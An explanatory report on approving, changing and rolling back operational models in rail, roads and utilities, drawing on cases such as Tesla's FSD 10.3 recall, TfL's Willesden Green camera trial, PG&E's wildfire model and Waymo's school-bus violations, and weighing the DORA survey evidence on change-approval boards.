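The fallback is the procedure used when the model is withdrawn or unavailable. For the approved use it is easy, because technicians can rely on the ordinary monthly inspections, which never stopped. If the metro had cancelled most of those inspections, it would have to restart them with its remaining staff. If it had kept only enough technicians to handle the model's 106 alarms a month, inspecting all 300 trains once would take nearly three months.

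The Office of Rail and Road wants Great British Railways to show that it can keep safe control of its operations in normal, degraded and abnormal conditions. A written procedure is weak evidence of this, and a rehearsal is better because it may reveal a missing form or a technician who has never done the job without the list.

Every three months, the invented metro could run for one night as though the model had failed, without warning the shift, and time how long staff took to notice and to start the old procedure. For a dispatching model, a quiet Sunday evening would be a better time than the morning peak. Eventually, though, the metro would have to rehearse under some pressure to learn whether dispatchers could cope.

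If the fallback is an earlier version of the model, engineers have to keep that version working. They need the old program, its settings and a computer that can run it. They should also run it on live data now and then, because a version that nobody has run for a year may need a database column that someone has since deleted.

### What rollback cannot restore

Rollback, the return to an earlier model or procedure after a problem, can take a few minutes. The operation around the model may have changed in ways that take much longer to undo:

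- Skipped inspections leave a backlog of unchecked doors.
- Technicians may have lost the ability to find a fault without being told where to look. Newer staff may never have had it, and the people who could teach them may have retired.
- Data formats may have changed. If the new model needed readings every second and the old one used daily averages, the old model may not run, or it may run on wrongly converted data, which is worse.
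- The records themselves are different, because every repair after an alarm removed a fault that an older model would have needed to learn from.

The metro can prepare for each of these before a change. It can keep inspecting a random tenth of the fleet on the old schedule, have each technician do a few inspections a month without the list, and store readings in both formats until the new version has proved reliable. The savings promised for the new model should account for the cost of these measures. If cancelling inspections makes sense only when the metro also gives up the means of restarting them, the plan is much riskier than it looks in the budget.

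### Tesla's withdrawal of version 10.3

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software update to owners with early access to its Full Self-Driving Beta, which was a driver-assistance program despite its name. The update was commonly known as version 10.3, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*. By Sunday morning, customers were reporting collision warnings and emergency braking when there was nothing to hit.

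Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), in the version the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that December, gives the sequence:

| When | What Tesla did |
|---|---|
| Sunday 24 October, within hours of the first reports | Cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it; on affected cars, switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned to an earlier version, or both |
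| Sunday evening | Reproduced the fault, found its cause and built a corrected version |
| Overnight | Tested the corrected version |
| Monday morning | Began sending it out and switched the safety functions back on |
| Tuesday 26 October | Decided that the fault required a recall |

The cars had two computer chips, one of which went into sleep mode while the car was parked in certain standby modes. After the update, the chips could lose contact with each other when the car left standby. The neural networks that interpret video then ran less consistently, and the car could calculate a negative velocity for a nearby vehicle and brake. A test of the networks alone might have missed this fault because it began when the car left standby.

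Tesla acted very quickly. It knew of no crashes or injuries, and by 12 November every affected car had the corrected version or a later one. But cars on which Tesla had switched off automatic emergency braking lacked that safeguard until the correction arrived. Leaving it on could have caused a rear-end collision. Neither choice was clearly safe, and a company is better off deciding which it prefers before an incident forces it to choose.

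Tesla learned of the problem from customers. It linked 39 reports to the problem, about one for every 300 of the 11,728 cars, and its chronology mentions no automatic alert. The reports were enough to reveal the problem because sudden braking is hard to miss. Drivers would have been much less likely to notice cars braking slightly too late in rare situations.

Correcting the software did not remove Tesla's duty to report the defect. On 12 October, eleven days before the version 10.3 update, NHTSA (2021) had written to Tesla about an earlier update meant to help its cars detect emergency lights. NHTSA reminded Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall notice within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about a safety defect. Tesla first filed its notice about version 10.3 on 29 October, the fifth working day after the customers' first reports. By then, all but 17 of the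 affected cars had the correction, but the recall still put the cause and the number of cars on the public record. An operator can likewise treat each rollback as an incident to investigate, even if service has already returned to normal.

A response this fast is possible when a system is obviously malfunctioning. In October 2020, Tesla had given the same program a "rolling stop" function, which let cars pass some stop signs slowly without stopping. The company did not decide to disable it by recall until January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022). Monitoring for malfunctions would have found nothing wrong during those 15 months, because the cars were working as designed and the questionable part was Tesla's decision to allow the behaviour.

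### Which changes need new approval

Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo approves a specific combination of hardware, software, vehicle and use. It may add reviews for large changes, such as a new set of sensors or a new car model. When new software lets cars do more, such as drive on freeways as well as city streets, the company also reviews whether its operations and incident staff are ready to support it. Most operators have simpler systems, but they can define approval just as narrowly, so that a change to any part prompts them to ask whether the approval still holds.

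| Change | What could go wrong | Approval in the invented metro |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer records | Recall falls on some trains while the average improves | Technical review, unless an agreed plan covers it |
| New or replaced sensors | The same door produces different readings | A new test with the new readings |
| Higher or lower alarm level | More missed faults, or too many alarms | Technical and operational review |
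| More trains or another line | The model performs worse there | New decision by the director |
| Holding trains or cancelling inspections | An error now affects passengers | Full review as a new use |
| Supplier's update | Nobody at the metro knows what changed | No installation until the metro has rerun its test |
| Clearer screen layout | Technicians misread an alarm | A colleague's approval |

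A change to the alarm level is the most likely to escape notice, because an engineer can make it by editing one number. Suppose a lower level would raise recall from 80% to 85% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%. The metro would catch about 11 more faults a year and get about 1,093 more false alarms. Staff would do about 100 extra inspections for each extra fault caught, and all the extra inspections together would take 184 hours a year. The metro might think this worthwhile, but the night supervisor should have a say, since her staff would do the inspections.

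Retraining can go badly wrong once staff act on the model's alarms. When a technician repairs a door in time, the records show clear warning signs followed by no fault, so a model trained on them would learn that the signs are harmless. The more faults the old model and the technicians had prevented, the more misleading the records would be. Engineers should label these cases "repaired after alarm", then either exclude them from training or use the technician's findings to decide whether each was a real fault.

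Even if the contract lets the metro approve supplier updates, as Cohen advises, the supplier may not consider a small improvement an update. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has also identified untracked supplier changes as a weakness at financial firms. The metro can set its computers to block any version whose digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, doesn't match the one in the approval record.

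Urgent security repairs are the main exception. The metro may need to install one the same day, so the safety department could approve it alone, with a full review within a week. An operator should count how often it uses this exception, because a team in a hurry will classify too many changes as urgent.

### Pre-agreed change plans for medical devices

If every retraining needs a full review, either the reviewers spend much of their time on routine updates or the metro keeps an ageing model because updating it is too much trouble. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, can avoid this by letting a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes together with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again each time.

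The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note. The FDA's December 2024 edition describes the three parts of a plan in detail, and all three would carry over to the door-fault model fairly easily:

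| Part | What it contains | For the door-fault model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test | Retrain up to twice a year on the same sensors and train types; reset the alarm level to keep false alarms at 1% |
| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, testing and updating, with pass marks set beforehand | Test on trains and dates that are new to the model; release to 30 trains first |
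| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how to reduce the risks | Wrong labels from repaired doors; more alarms on cold nights |

The plan must also state what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or observed drift, and whether updates are automatic or need a person's decision. The FDA is willing to consider plans with automatic updates. Automatic updates would be a poor choice for the invented metro because its director has forbidden any unapproved change.

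The guidance's hypothetical examples show which changes a plan covers. In one, the plan allows a manufacturer to retrain a hospital monitor to reduce false alarms, provided its ability to detect patient instability stays within an agreed margin. If the retrained monitor can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this, it needs a new application. This applies even though the device has only improved, because the plan includes no agreed way to test such predictions. In another example, a skin-lesion program may move to new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum standard, but not to a heat-sensing camera. A manufacturer must also apply again if it makes a planned change to ventilator software but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its plan.

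The FDA recommends that manufacturers compare each new version of a device with the original as well as the previous version. Suppose the metro accepts any retrained model whose recall is no more than two points below the previous model's. Recall could fall from 80% to 70% over five updates, two points at a time, and every update would pass. If the metro also applied the two-point limit to the original model's recall, it would reject the second update.

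If a change fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. It may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception makes sense for a problem such as a damaged test file, but a team that may retest whenever it finds an excuse will eventually pass by luck. In the metro, the record keeper should decide whether a second test is justified.

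The test is the hardest part to carry over. Suppose the old and new models disagree on 10% of faults, and each is right on half of those. With 55 faults in the test, the 95% interval for the difference in recall would be about eight percentage points either way, so the metro couldn't rule out a drop of more than five points. To do that, it would need about 150 faults that weren't in the training data, which would take the whole fleet more than eight months to produce. The metro may therefore be unable to test each new model properly if it retrains twice a year.

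The FDA's guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan will generally be selling an unlawful device, and the agency can go to court. Nobody outside the metro would enforce the door model's plan in that way. The metro would have to let its safety department decide whether a change fits the plan, because the project team will be inclined to think that it does. If a supplier trains the model, the metro also needs to be a party to the plan, or it will have agreed in advance to changes that only the supplier examines.

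### How MCAS outgrew its assessment

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It took its values from a fixed table, to which Boeing added low-speed values during flight testing, according to Bellamy (2019). MCAS did not use machine learning, but its approval fell behind its design, and the same could happen just as easily with a machine-learning model.

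Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It later modified the software to act at low speeds as well, where the aircraft's nose also tended to rise. JATR (2019), a review by an international panel of aviation authorities, describes a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. After faulty readings from a sensor, MCAS pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people, in October 2018 and March 2019.

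The assessment of an MCAS failure depended partly on how quickly pilots could respond. Certain failures count as "catastrophic" and require special safeguards if pilots need at least ten seconds to counter them. Boeing concluded that pilots could react in four seconds or less, which helped to put the failure in the milder "major" class, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Boeing did not rerun its safety assessments for the updated MCAS, though it had good reason to, because pilots have less room for delay when the software pushes harder. Nobody can know whether a new assessment would have changed the design, but the people responsible for judging its safety would have had to consider whether it should change.

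American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that Boeing also did not send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) any certification documents detailing the change. The FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and Boeing had not identified MCAS as one, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. Britain's railways have a similar weakness, since whoever proposes a change also decides whether it is significant.

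The FAA's test pilots knew about the low-speed change to MCAS in the summer of 2016. But the FAA representative who approved the changes to the aircraft told investigators that nobody had mentioned the MCAS changes, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA had badly misunderstood MCAS, although both it and Boeing had followed the established process.

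A change to what a model is allowed to do should therefore go back to each person whose earlier judgement depended on the old limits, not just to someone in the approving organisation. If the invented metro's project team let the door model hold trains in the depot, the night supervisor would find out on the first night. But the data specialist, who had accepted a 1% false-alarm rate when an alarm led only to a ten-minute inspection, might never hear of it.

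Those people also need test results for the right version. Some of the 737 MAX's final control-system flight tests in late 2016 used the older, weaker MCAS because Boeing was still updating the software, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. The metro's record keeper can prevent this mistake in a minute by comparing the version number on the test results with the one on the request.

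## What reviews caught and missed in documented cases

The Nimrod and 737 MAX inquiries began with fatal crashes, so they mostly explain what reviewers missed. In five cases where nobody died, reviews caught some faults and missed others. A trial in London exposed several faults before the operator committed to the system, and outside reviewers in California found gaps in a wildfire model that a utility was already using. Faults were discovered in New York only when motorists were wrongly ticketed, in Wales only when a train driver noticed a wrong speed on the cab display, and in Texas only when cameras on school buses filmed robotaxis driving past.

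In each case, it helps to ask what the reviewers had to approve, what evidence they examined, what they found, what emerged later, and which earlier check could have revealed it.

### Willesden Green's camera alerts

In October 2022 Transport for London (TfL) began a year-long software trial at Willesden Green Underground station. The software analysed live camera images and alerted supervisors to incidents such as a person on the track. TfL's review of the trial, *Smart Stations*, was meant to inform a decision on whether to extend the system to other stations. A steering group with members from operations, safety and data protection oversaw the work. The technology department that ran the trial also chaired the group, so the group was not independent of the project.

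Before switching on each type of alert, staff acted out the behaviour in front of the cameras, both to train the models and to test them. One of them pretended to fall on the stairs, and a police officer posed around the station with a machete and a handgun. TfL was pleased with the results. Live use then exposed problems that the acted scenes had not:

| Alert | What happened in live use | What TfL did |
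|---|---|---|
| Person passing a platform-end gate | The system correctly detected the driver whenever a train emptied its passengers there | Removed one gate from the system |
| Bicycle or e-scooter | The model couldn't tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter | Switched the alert off |
| Litter | The model accurately detected newspapers and paper cups, which frustrated staff | Switched the alert off |
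| Two people passing a ticket gate together | The system flagged parents with their children | Excluded people shorter than the gate |

The litter model would have passed a test of precision, because what it flagged was litter. The mistake was assuming that supervisors wanted an alert for every piece of it. TfL cites its failure to recognise how often trains emptied at the station as a key lesson, and any supervisor there could probably have told it how often this happened. Replaying a few days of recorded video, including the school run, would have exposed the problem with parents and children.

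TfL's summary figures make the alerts look more accurate and useful than they probably were. The system sent supervisors about 19,000 alerts, or 55 a day. They acknowledged more than 60% of these and marked only 1%, about 190, as invalid. But the bicycle and scooter alert alone went off 644 times before TfL abandoned it because so many of its alerts were false, so supervisors probably left many false alerts unmarked. They could also choose "valid, no action required", which covered correct detections that nobody needed to act on.

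Using the dashboard was voluntary, and some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days late, which raised the average response time. TfL then set the system to acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour, which would lower the average even if nobody had looked at the screen. The share of alerts that a person opened within five minutes would have been a less misleading measure.

Staff acknowledged only 36% of alerts about people who lingered on the platform or stood too close to the edge. TfL had based some of these alerts on behaviour seen before suicide attempts. Supervisors may have acted without acknowledging an alert, and TfL reports a large increase in announcements asking passengers to step back. But the trial showed that supervisors often didn't respond on the dashboard, which a laboratory test of the models could not have shown.

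The trial revealed much less about what the system missed. For fare evasion, the team watched hours of recordings, noted the incidents the model missed, and used them to improve it. The system raised six weapons alerts during the year, including those from staged tests, and the station had no reported weapons incidents. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the model would detect a real attacker's knife under a coat or in a crowd.

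Some failures were unrelated to machine learning. Expected alerts didn't appear because a graphics processor broke, and the system went offline for several days when a SIM card used up its data allowance. A dashboard looks much the same when the system is broken as when the station is quiet. In response, TfL added reports showing whether each camera was online and how many images the system was processing per second.

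The trial's purpose also changed. TfL had agreed to blur every face, but when it extended the trial after six months, it approved unblurred images of suspected fare evaders to identify repeat offenders. Its privacy staff updated their assessment for the new use, as they should when a system approved for safety is used for prosecution. The new process depended on station staff reporting the offenders they saw, but they sent in too few reports to build a single case before the trial ended.

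### PG&E's wildfire model

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, uses a model to predict where its local power lines are most likely to cause a damaging wildfire. For each 100-metre square along the lines, the model multiplies the probability that the lines will start a fire there by the expected damage. Company experts use the results to decide where to work first.

PG&E's *2021 Wildfire Distribution Risk Model Overview* (2021) gives the model's release date as 15 October 2020. The consulting firm E3 began its outside review in March 2021, when PG&E was already using the model, so E3 could recommend improvements but couldn't decide whether the model should enter use. E3 reported its findings in *E3 Review of PG&E's 2021 Wildfire Distribution Risk Model* (Orans, DeBenedictis and colleagues, 2021), which PG&E commissioned but did not edit.

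PG&E tested its new model and the one it had used before on the fires its equipment started in 2019, which were not in the new model's training data. The old model's AUC was 0.5, no better than random guessing. The new model's was 0.74 for fires involving power lines and 0.64 for fires involving vegetation. PG&E had replaced the old model because it predicted poorly. A similar test on an earlier year's fires might have exposed the problem before the company relied on that model.

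Orans and colleagues warn that AUC measures only part of a model's performance. PG&E can work on only the riskiest few percent of its network at first, and two models with the same AUC can differ greatly in how many future fire locations they place in that group. A more useful test for PG&E would be to count how many of the next year's fires started in the 5% of the network that the model ranked riskiest.

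They also asked PG&E for a list showing how the new model had changed where the company planned to work, but PG&E couldn't provide one. An internal PG&E presentation indicates a significant shift in the top 100 zones between two models, but a new ranking doesn't show that anyone moved a work crew because of it. Without a record of what the experts would have chosen on their own, a later reviewer can't tell whether the model improved their decisions or merely matched them.

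The documentation had other gaps, including how the model related to PG&E's separate system for deciding when to shut off power. When E3 presented a draft of its findings in April 2021, PG&E improved the documentation by providing more material, some old and some newly written. Orans and colleagues say that without this material, the documents would not have supported PG&E's choice of method.

That method, called maximum entropy, comes mainly from ecology. It compares conditions at places where fires started with conditions elsewhere, and assumes that a factor such as humidity has no effect unless the data show one. This is a cautious approach when a model has only a few hundred fires to learn from. PG&E also chose it because other methods would have taken longer to prepare. The company gave E3 a table comparing the methods' features, and E3 recommended comparing the method's results directly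 with those of a more ordinary machine-learning model.

The reviewers were reassured partly because most of the equipment that PG&E's model rated riskiest was in districts that California had already classed as having a high fire threat. But PG&E had trained the model only on fires from those districts during the fire season. This cut the number of fires involving power lines in the training data from 850 to 240, and the number involving vegetation from 470 to 220. A model trained only on fires in certain districts will tend to associate risk with the conditions there, so its agreement with the official map is weak evidence that it works.

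The review also left out the fire simulations used to estimate damage, although Orans and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates had a relatively large effect on the results. Five years later, the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board (2026), a Californian state body, warned that the fire-spread models utilities most commonly use for such simulations rely on equations from laboratory tests at lower wind speeds. In stronger winds, flying embers change how a fire spreads. The warning covers utilities in general and doesn't show that PG&E ranked any particular line wrongly.

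Such an error could change the ranking, though, if it affected some places more than others. Suppose line A has a 2% chance of starting a fire that would do 100 units of damage, and line B has a 1% chance of starting one that would do 150. Their risks are 2 and 1.5, so the utility works on A first. If B is on a windy ridge where the simulation shows only half of the real damage, B's true risk is 3 and the utility should work on B first. If the simulation showed only half of the damage everywhere, both risks would be twice what the utility calculated, but A would still come first.

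Fire statistics can't show whether the new model helped. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board (2025) found no strong overall trend in fires or ignitions from electrical equipment, but it did find a decline in ignitions in the high-threat districts where utilities concentrate their efforts. The decline is encouraging, but utilities also shut off power in those districts in dangerous weather, which prevents some fires and makes it hard to tell how many would otherwise have started. The board also says that limited data make an independent analysis difficult.

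### New York's bus-lane tickets

New York's bus cameras produced wrong tickets in 2024 because their map lacked some legal parking zones and because fines went out during a warning period. Fines sent during the warning period accounted for about 3,000 of the roughly 3,800 wrong tickets, according to Rose. The public account comes mainly from officials' statements to reporters, and the city's Department of Transportation declined to explain how its reviewers had missed so many errors.

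Some of the errors should have been visible in a single image. One driver told NBC New York that the photograph on his ticket showed him parked before the start of the bus lane. A reviewer who knew the street's parking rules could have caught that error without seeing the faulty map.

Reviewers may have had very little time for each violation. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the 40,000 violations a day from all the department's cameras would take 333 hours, which is about 42 people doing nothing else for eight hours. The department would not tell NBC New York how many reviewers it had.

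Catching the warning-period mistake required no human judgement, because a route still in its warning period should have no fines. A program that counted the fines on each route every night would have exposed the problem on the first day, before most of the 3,000 tickets had gone out. The MTA would have needed to run this count separately from the ticketing software, which evidently had the wrong dates or ignored them.

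Finding the errors fell largely to drivers. George Han received about a dozen tickets, three of them in one day. He had little success contesting them in court, and the apologies came only after a television station reported on his case. Anyone who looked at the tickets together would have seen a strong sign of a mapping error, because they were all for the same car in the same legal spot.

In 2026 the MTA said that cameras on more than one bus must capture a violation before city employees review it. The second bus helps show that the car didn't just stop for a moment. But if both buses use the same faulty map, both will be wrong about whether parking is legal there.

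An audit of the same department's speed cameras by the New York City Comptroller (2024) found the opposite problem. It concluded that the department issued tickets accurately but did not properly review the cases its contractor had rejected, which may have cost the city more than $100 million. The auditors recommended changing the contract to give the department full access to the rejected images, and the department agreed.

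Human review also let wrong tickets through outside New York. Rutgers CUPR's *Human review, responsibility should be the 'core feature' of AI solutions, official* reports that the transit district serving Alameda, California, sent $110 tickets to some drivers who had parked legally away from a bus stop. That agency, too, said people reviewed the cases.

### Missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

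The Cambrian line in Wales has no ordinary lineside signals. Since 2011 a computer system has sent each train its maximum permitted speed, which appears on a display in the cab. The software doesn't use machine learning, but it failed in a way that could easily occur in a system that does.

On the evening of 19 October 2017, the signalling computer for the Cambrian Coast line restarted automatically. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains that the temporary speed restrictions did not load, although a screen showed that they had. The next morning, four trains ran without them. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where a temporary limit of 30 km/h was supposed to give people enough warning to get clear.

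A train that sets off the crossing's warning from 250 metres away arrives 30 seconds later at 30 km/h, but only about 11 seconds later at 80 km/h. A farmer moving slow machinery across the line might need more than 11 seconds.

RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018) records that the problem came to light because a train driver told the signaller that the speed on the cab display did not reflect the temporary restrictions. No accident resulted. The driver had another source of information and was willing to question the computer. A new driver, or one who trusted the display completely, might have said nothing.

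The obvious earlier test would have been to set a temporary speed restriction, restart the computer, and check the speed limit displayed on a train. Checking the control-room screen would not have been enough, because the screen was wrong. The six years of service before the incident could have tested for this fault only if the computer had restarted under similar conditions.

After the incident, RAIB recommended that railway clients state clearly what safety justification and documentation they expect from each supplier, and keep safety evidence traceable throughout a project's life. Without these records, an engineer who changes a system years later may not know that another part relies on the restart working properly. Stewart (2024) reports in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* that the regulator did not close two of the recommendations until March 2024.

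The invented metro's door-fault model could fail in a similar way. If the 1 a.m. update stopped and the depot's screen kept showing yesterday's list under today's date, technicians would inspect the wrong trains without realizing it. The metro could test for this by deliberately stopping the update and checking what a technician sees.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In 2025 Waymo's robotaxis sometimes stopped correctly but set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm, according to the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

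The filing also mentions features that Waymo designed to stop its cars from impeding priority vehicles. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that two of Waymo's readiness criteria, obeying traffic law and not obstructing other vehicles, came into conflict. A car that waits behind a school bus has to put obeying the law first. Testing each criterion separately could miss this conflict.

The recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 until shortly before 5 November, so an update may have introduced the fault. But Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. If any of those happened before 20 August, the update can't be the whole explanation.

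NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the first federal investigation, which began on 17 October 2025. Much of the later evidence came from the Austin school district in Texas, whose buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. These cameras did not depend on Waymo's software. If that software wrongly registered a bus's flashing lights as off, the robotaxi's log might show a legal manoeuvre, but the bus camera would still show the lights flashing.

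Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that Waymo had updated its software by November, but the district said there were five more violations that month, after the updates. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at the start and end of the school day until it could show that its cars would obey the law, and Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall in December, it said it believed the fixes were sufficient. By late January the district had counted 23 violations, some after the recall.

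Waymo's case against a pause has some merit. The company said that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the violations had led to a collision, and that it was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. If they did do better, withdrawing them might put more children at risk, because some passengers would travel with worse drivers instead. But the district asked for a pause of a few hours a day near schools, and the company already knew that its first fix hadn't stopped the violations.

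Waymo could also have tested a fix quickly because its cars encountered buses so often. If a corrected version still passed a bus illegally once in 1,000 encounters, the company would have a 74% chance of seeing no violation in 300 encounters. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. At thousands of encounters a week, this would take a few weeks at most. Waymo could have driven cars near schools with a safety driver at the wheel and compared the cars' logs with the videos from the buses.

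A software fix couldn't prevent every violation, because people sometimes made the final decision. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Stopping and requesting help was the correct response. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers may well be fair, but passing a stopped school bus still endangers children crossing the road.

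TÜV SÜD had audited Waymo's remote-assistance programme a few months earlier and found that it followed industry best practice. One wrong answer shows the limits of examining training and procedures without measuring how often staff answer correctly, though it doesn't show that the audit was wrong. Waymo could measure this by showing assistants recorded scenes, including school buses whose flashing lights are partly hidden or hard to see in the sun, and counting their mistakes.

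The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation into the Austin incidents to recommend ways to prevent similar ones. Then, on 9 November 2026, federal regulators opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. The regulators will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

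The timing is evidence against the fix, but not conclusive, because more driving or more schools looking for violations could also have raised the count after November 2025. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but few school buses run during the summer holidays, and police can cite a car only if somebody records what it did. The rate of violations per thousand encounters with school buses, checked against footage from the buses' cameras, would be much more informative than either count.

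### Types of error and when people found them

Published cases overrepresent failed reviews because operators usually don't publicise a problem, such as a data leak, that reviewers find and engineers repair. Suppose reviewers catch 90 of 100 defects before service and nobody writes about them, while newspapers report five of the ten that get through. A reader would find five failed reviews and no successful ones. The table below therefore shows kinds of error that have occurred but doesn't indicate how common each one is.

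| Type of error | Found by a review or trial | Found in service or after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation gaps | PG&E had no record of how its model changed the company's work (outside review, after release) | RAIB called for traceable safety evidence after the Cambrian incident |
| Weak test design | Acted scenes at Willesden Green left out parents with children (live trial) | PG&E's old model was no better than chance (test on 2019 fires) |
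| Wrong site data or assumptions | TfL's team didn't know how often trains emptied at the station (live trial) | New York's bus cameras lacked legal parking zones (ticketed drivers) |
| Rare situations | No example in these cases | Speed limits disappeared after a computer restart (train driver) |
| Interaction with staff | Supervisors ignored alerts or acknowledged them late (live trial) | A remote assistant told a Waymo car that a bus's signals were off (federal investigation) |
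| Later changes | No example in these cases | Waymo's cars still passed school buses after an update meant to stop this (school-bus cameras) |

The two gaps in the middle column may exist only because nobody published the successes. But a single review before launch would also probably do worst in these two areas, because a rare situation may not arise during a trial and a later change does not yet exist. Reviewers can partly compensate by creating the rare situation on purpose, as with a deliberate restart, and by testing each fix as carefully as the system it is meant to repair.

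## Whether approval gates reduce operational failures

To learn whether approval gates make an operation more reliable, someone has to compare failure rates with and without a gate in otherwise similar operations. Examples of faults that reviewers caught or missed can't show whether gates have that effect.

The comparison also has to include the failures that a gate causes by delaying good models. Suppose the invented metro's door-fault model ran on all 300 trains, and technicians prevented half of the 175 faults it flags in a year. The metro would avoid about seven disabling faults a month, so a review that delayed the model by three months would lead to about 22 faults that could have been prevented. The delay could easily be worth it if the review stopped a dangerous change, but a metro that counted only the bad changes its reviewers stopped would leave those 22 faults out of the comparison.

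The large studies of approval discussed here cover ordinary software, mostly at technology companies and financial firms, so they provide only indirect evidence about models in transport and utilities. They are still worth examining because people cite them as proof that approval boards don't work.

### What the DORA surveys found

In *Accelerate*, a 2018 book about how companies deliver software, Forsgren, Humble and Kim called approval of changes by somebody outside the team, such as a manager or a change advisory board, "worse than having no change approval process at all". They found that outside approval was associated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures. It had no correlation with the change failure rate, the share of changes that cause an incident or have to be reversed.

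The book draws on four years of research by Forsgren and colleagues, including the State of DevOps surveys. DevOps is a way of working in which the people who write software and those who run it share responsibility for both. The finding goes back at least to Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, which analysed more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries. In that report, outside approval had a large negative effect on delivery speed and "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes". It had no effect on recovery time, although the later book reported that recovery was slower.

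DORA, which grew out of this work, surveyed almost 1,000 people on the same question for its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*. Respondents whose organisations required formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers". DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, but its results supported its warning that slow approval encourages teams to save up changes, which makes each release larger and riskier.

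One sentence in the 2019 report says that heavy approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates" in earlier research, which literally means that heavy approval went with fewer failures. The wording is probably a mistake, since the 2014 report found almost no effect.

### What a survey like this could detect

DORA's respondents estimated what percentage of changes to their main application had degraded the service and needed a repair; they did not submit incident records. They chose from six bands, the lowest of which was 0–15%, so respondents would give the same answer whether 2% or 14% of their company's changes failed.

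If an approval board cut the failure rate from 4% to 2%, it would prevent half of all failed changes, but DORA's survey would not show the improvement because both rates fall within the same answer range, 0–15%. That range was the median answer for three of the four performance groups, so the survey had little chance of detecting differences among companies that were already fairly reliable.

In its 2014 survey, Puppet Labs found that the change failure rate did not correlate with any specific practice, including automated testing and version control, which keeps a record of every change to the software. If that is a reason to abolish approval boards, it is an equally good reason to abolish automated testing, which Puppet Labs strongly recommends. More likely, the measure was too noisy to show the effect of any one practice.

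Puppet Labs left the change failure rate out of its definition of good performance because it didn't correlate with the other three measures. A decade later, according to RedMonk (2025), it was still an outlier, and DORA added a "rework rate", the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a problem in live service. DORA had also changed its measure of recovery time in 2023, because earlier versions mixed failures caused by a change with those caused by something else, such as a data-centre outage, which no approval board could have prevented.

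The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence than it seems, because DORA partly defines performance as speed. It groups respondents by how often they deploy, how long a change takes to go live, how quickly they recover and how many changes fail. Approval delays changes, so it pushes a company towards the bottom group even if it does no other harm. The typical low performer deployed between once a month and once every six months. The invented metro plans to retrain its door model no more than twice a year, so it would look like a low performer on deployment frequency however reliable its trains were.

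A survey taken at a single moment cannot show whether the approvals or the failures came first. DORA itself notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. For example, companies where 20% of software changes fail might set up approval boards and reduce the rate to 12%, while other companies might have had a 12% rate all along without boards. A survey taken afterwards would show the same failure rate in both groups and no sign that the boards had helped.

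Company size could make approvals look more harmful than they are. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and suggested that heavy procedures and tightly connected systems were among the reasons. When a company has both, it is hard to tell how much of its poor performance is due to approvals.

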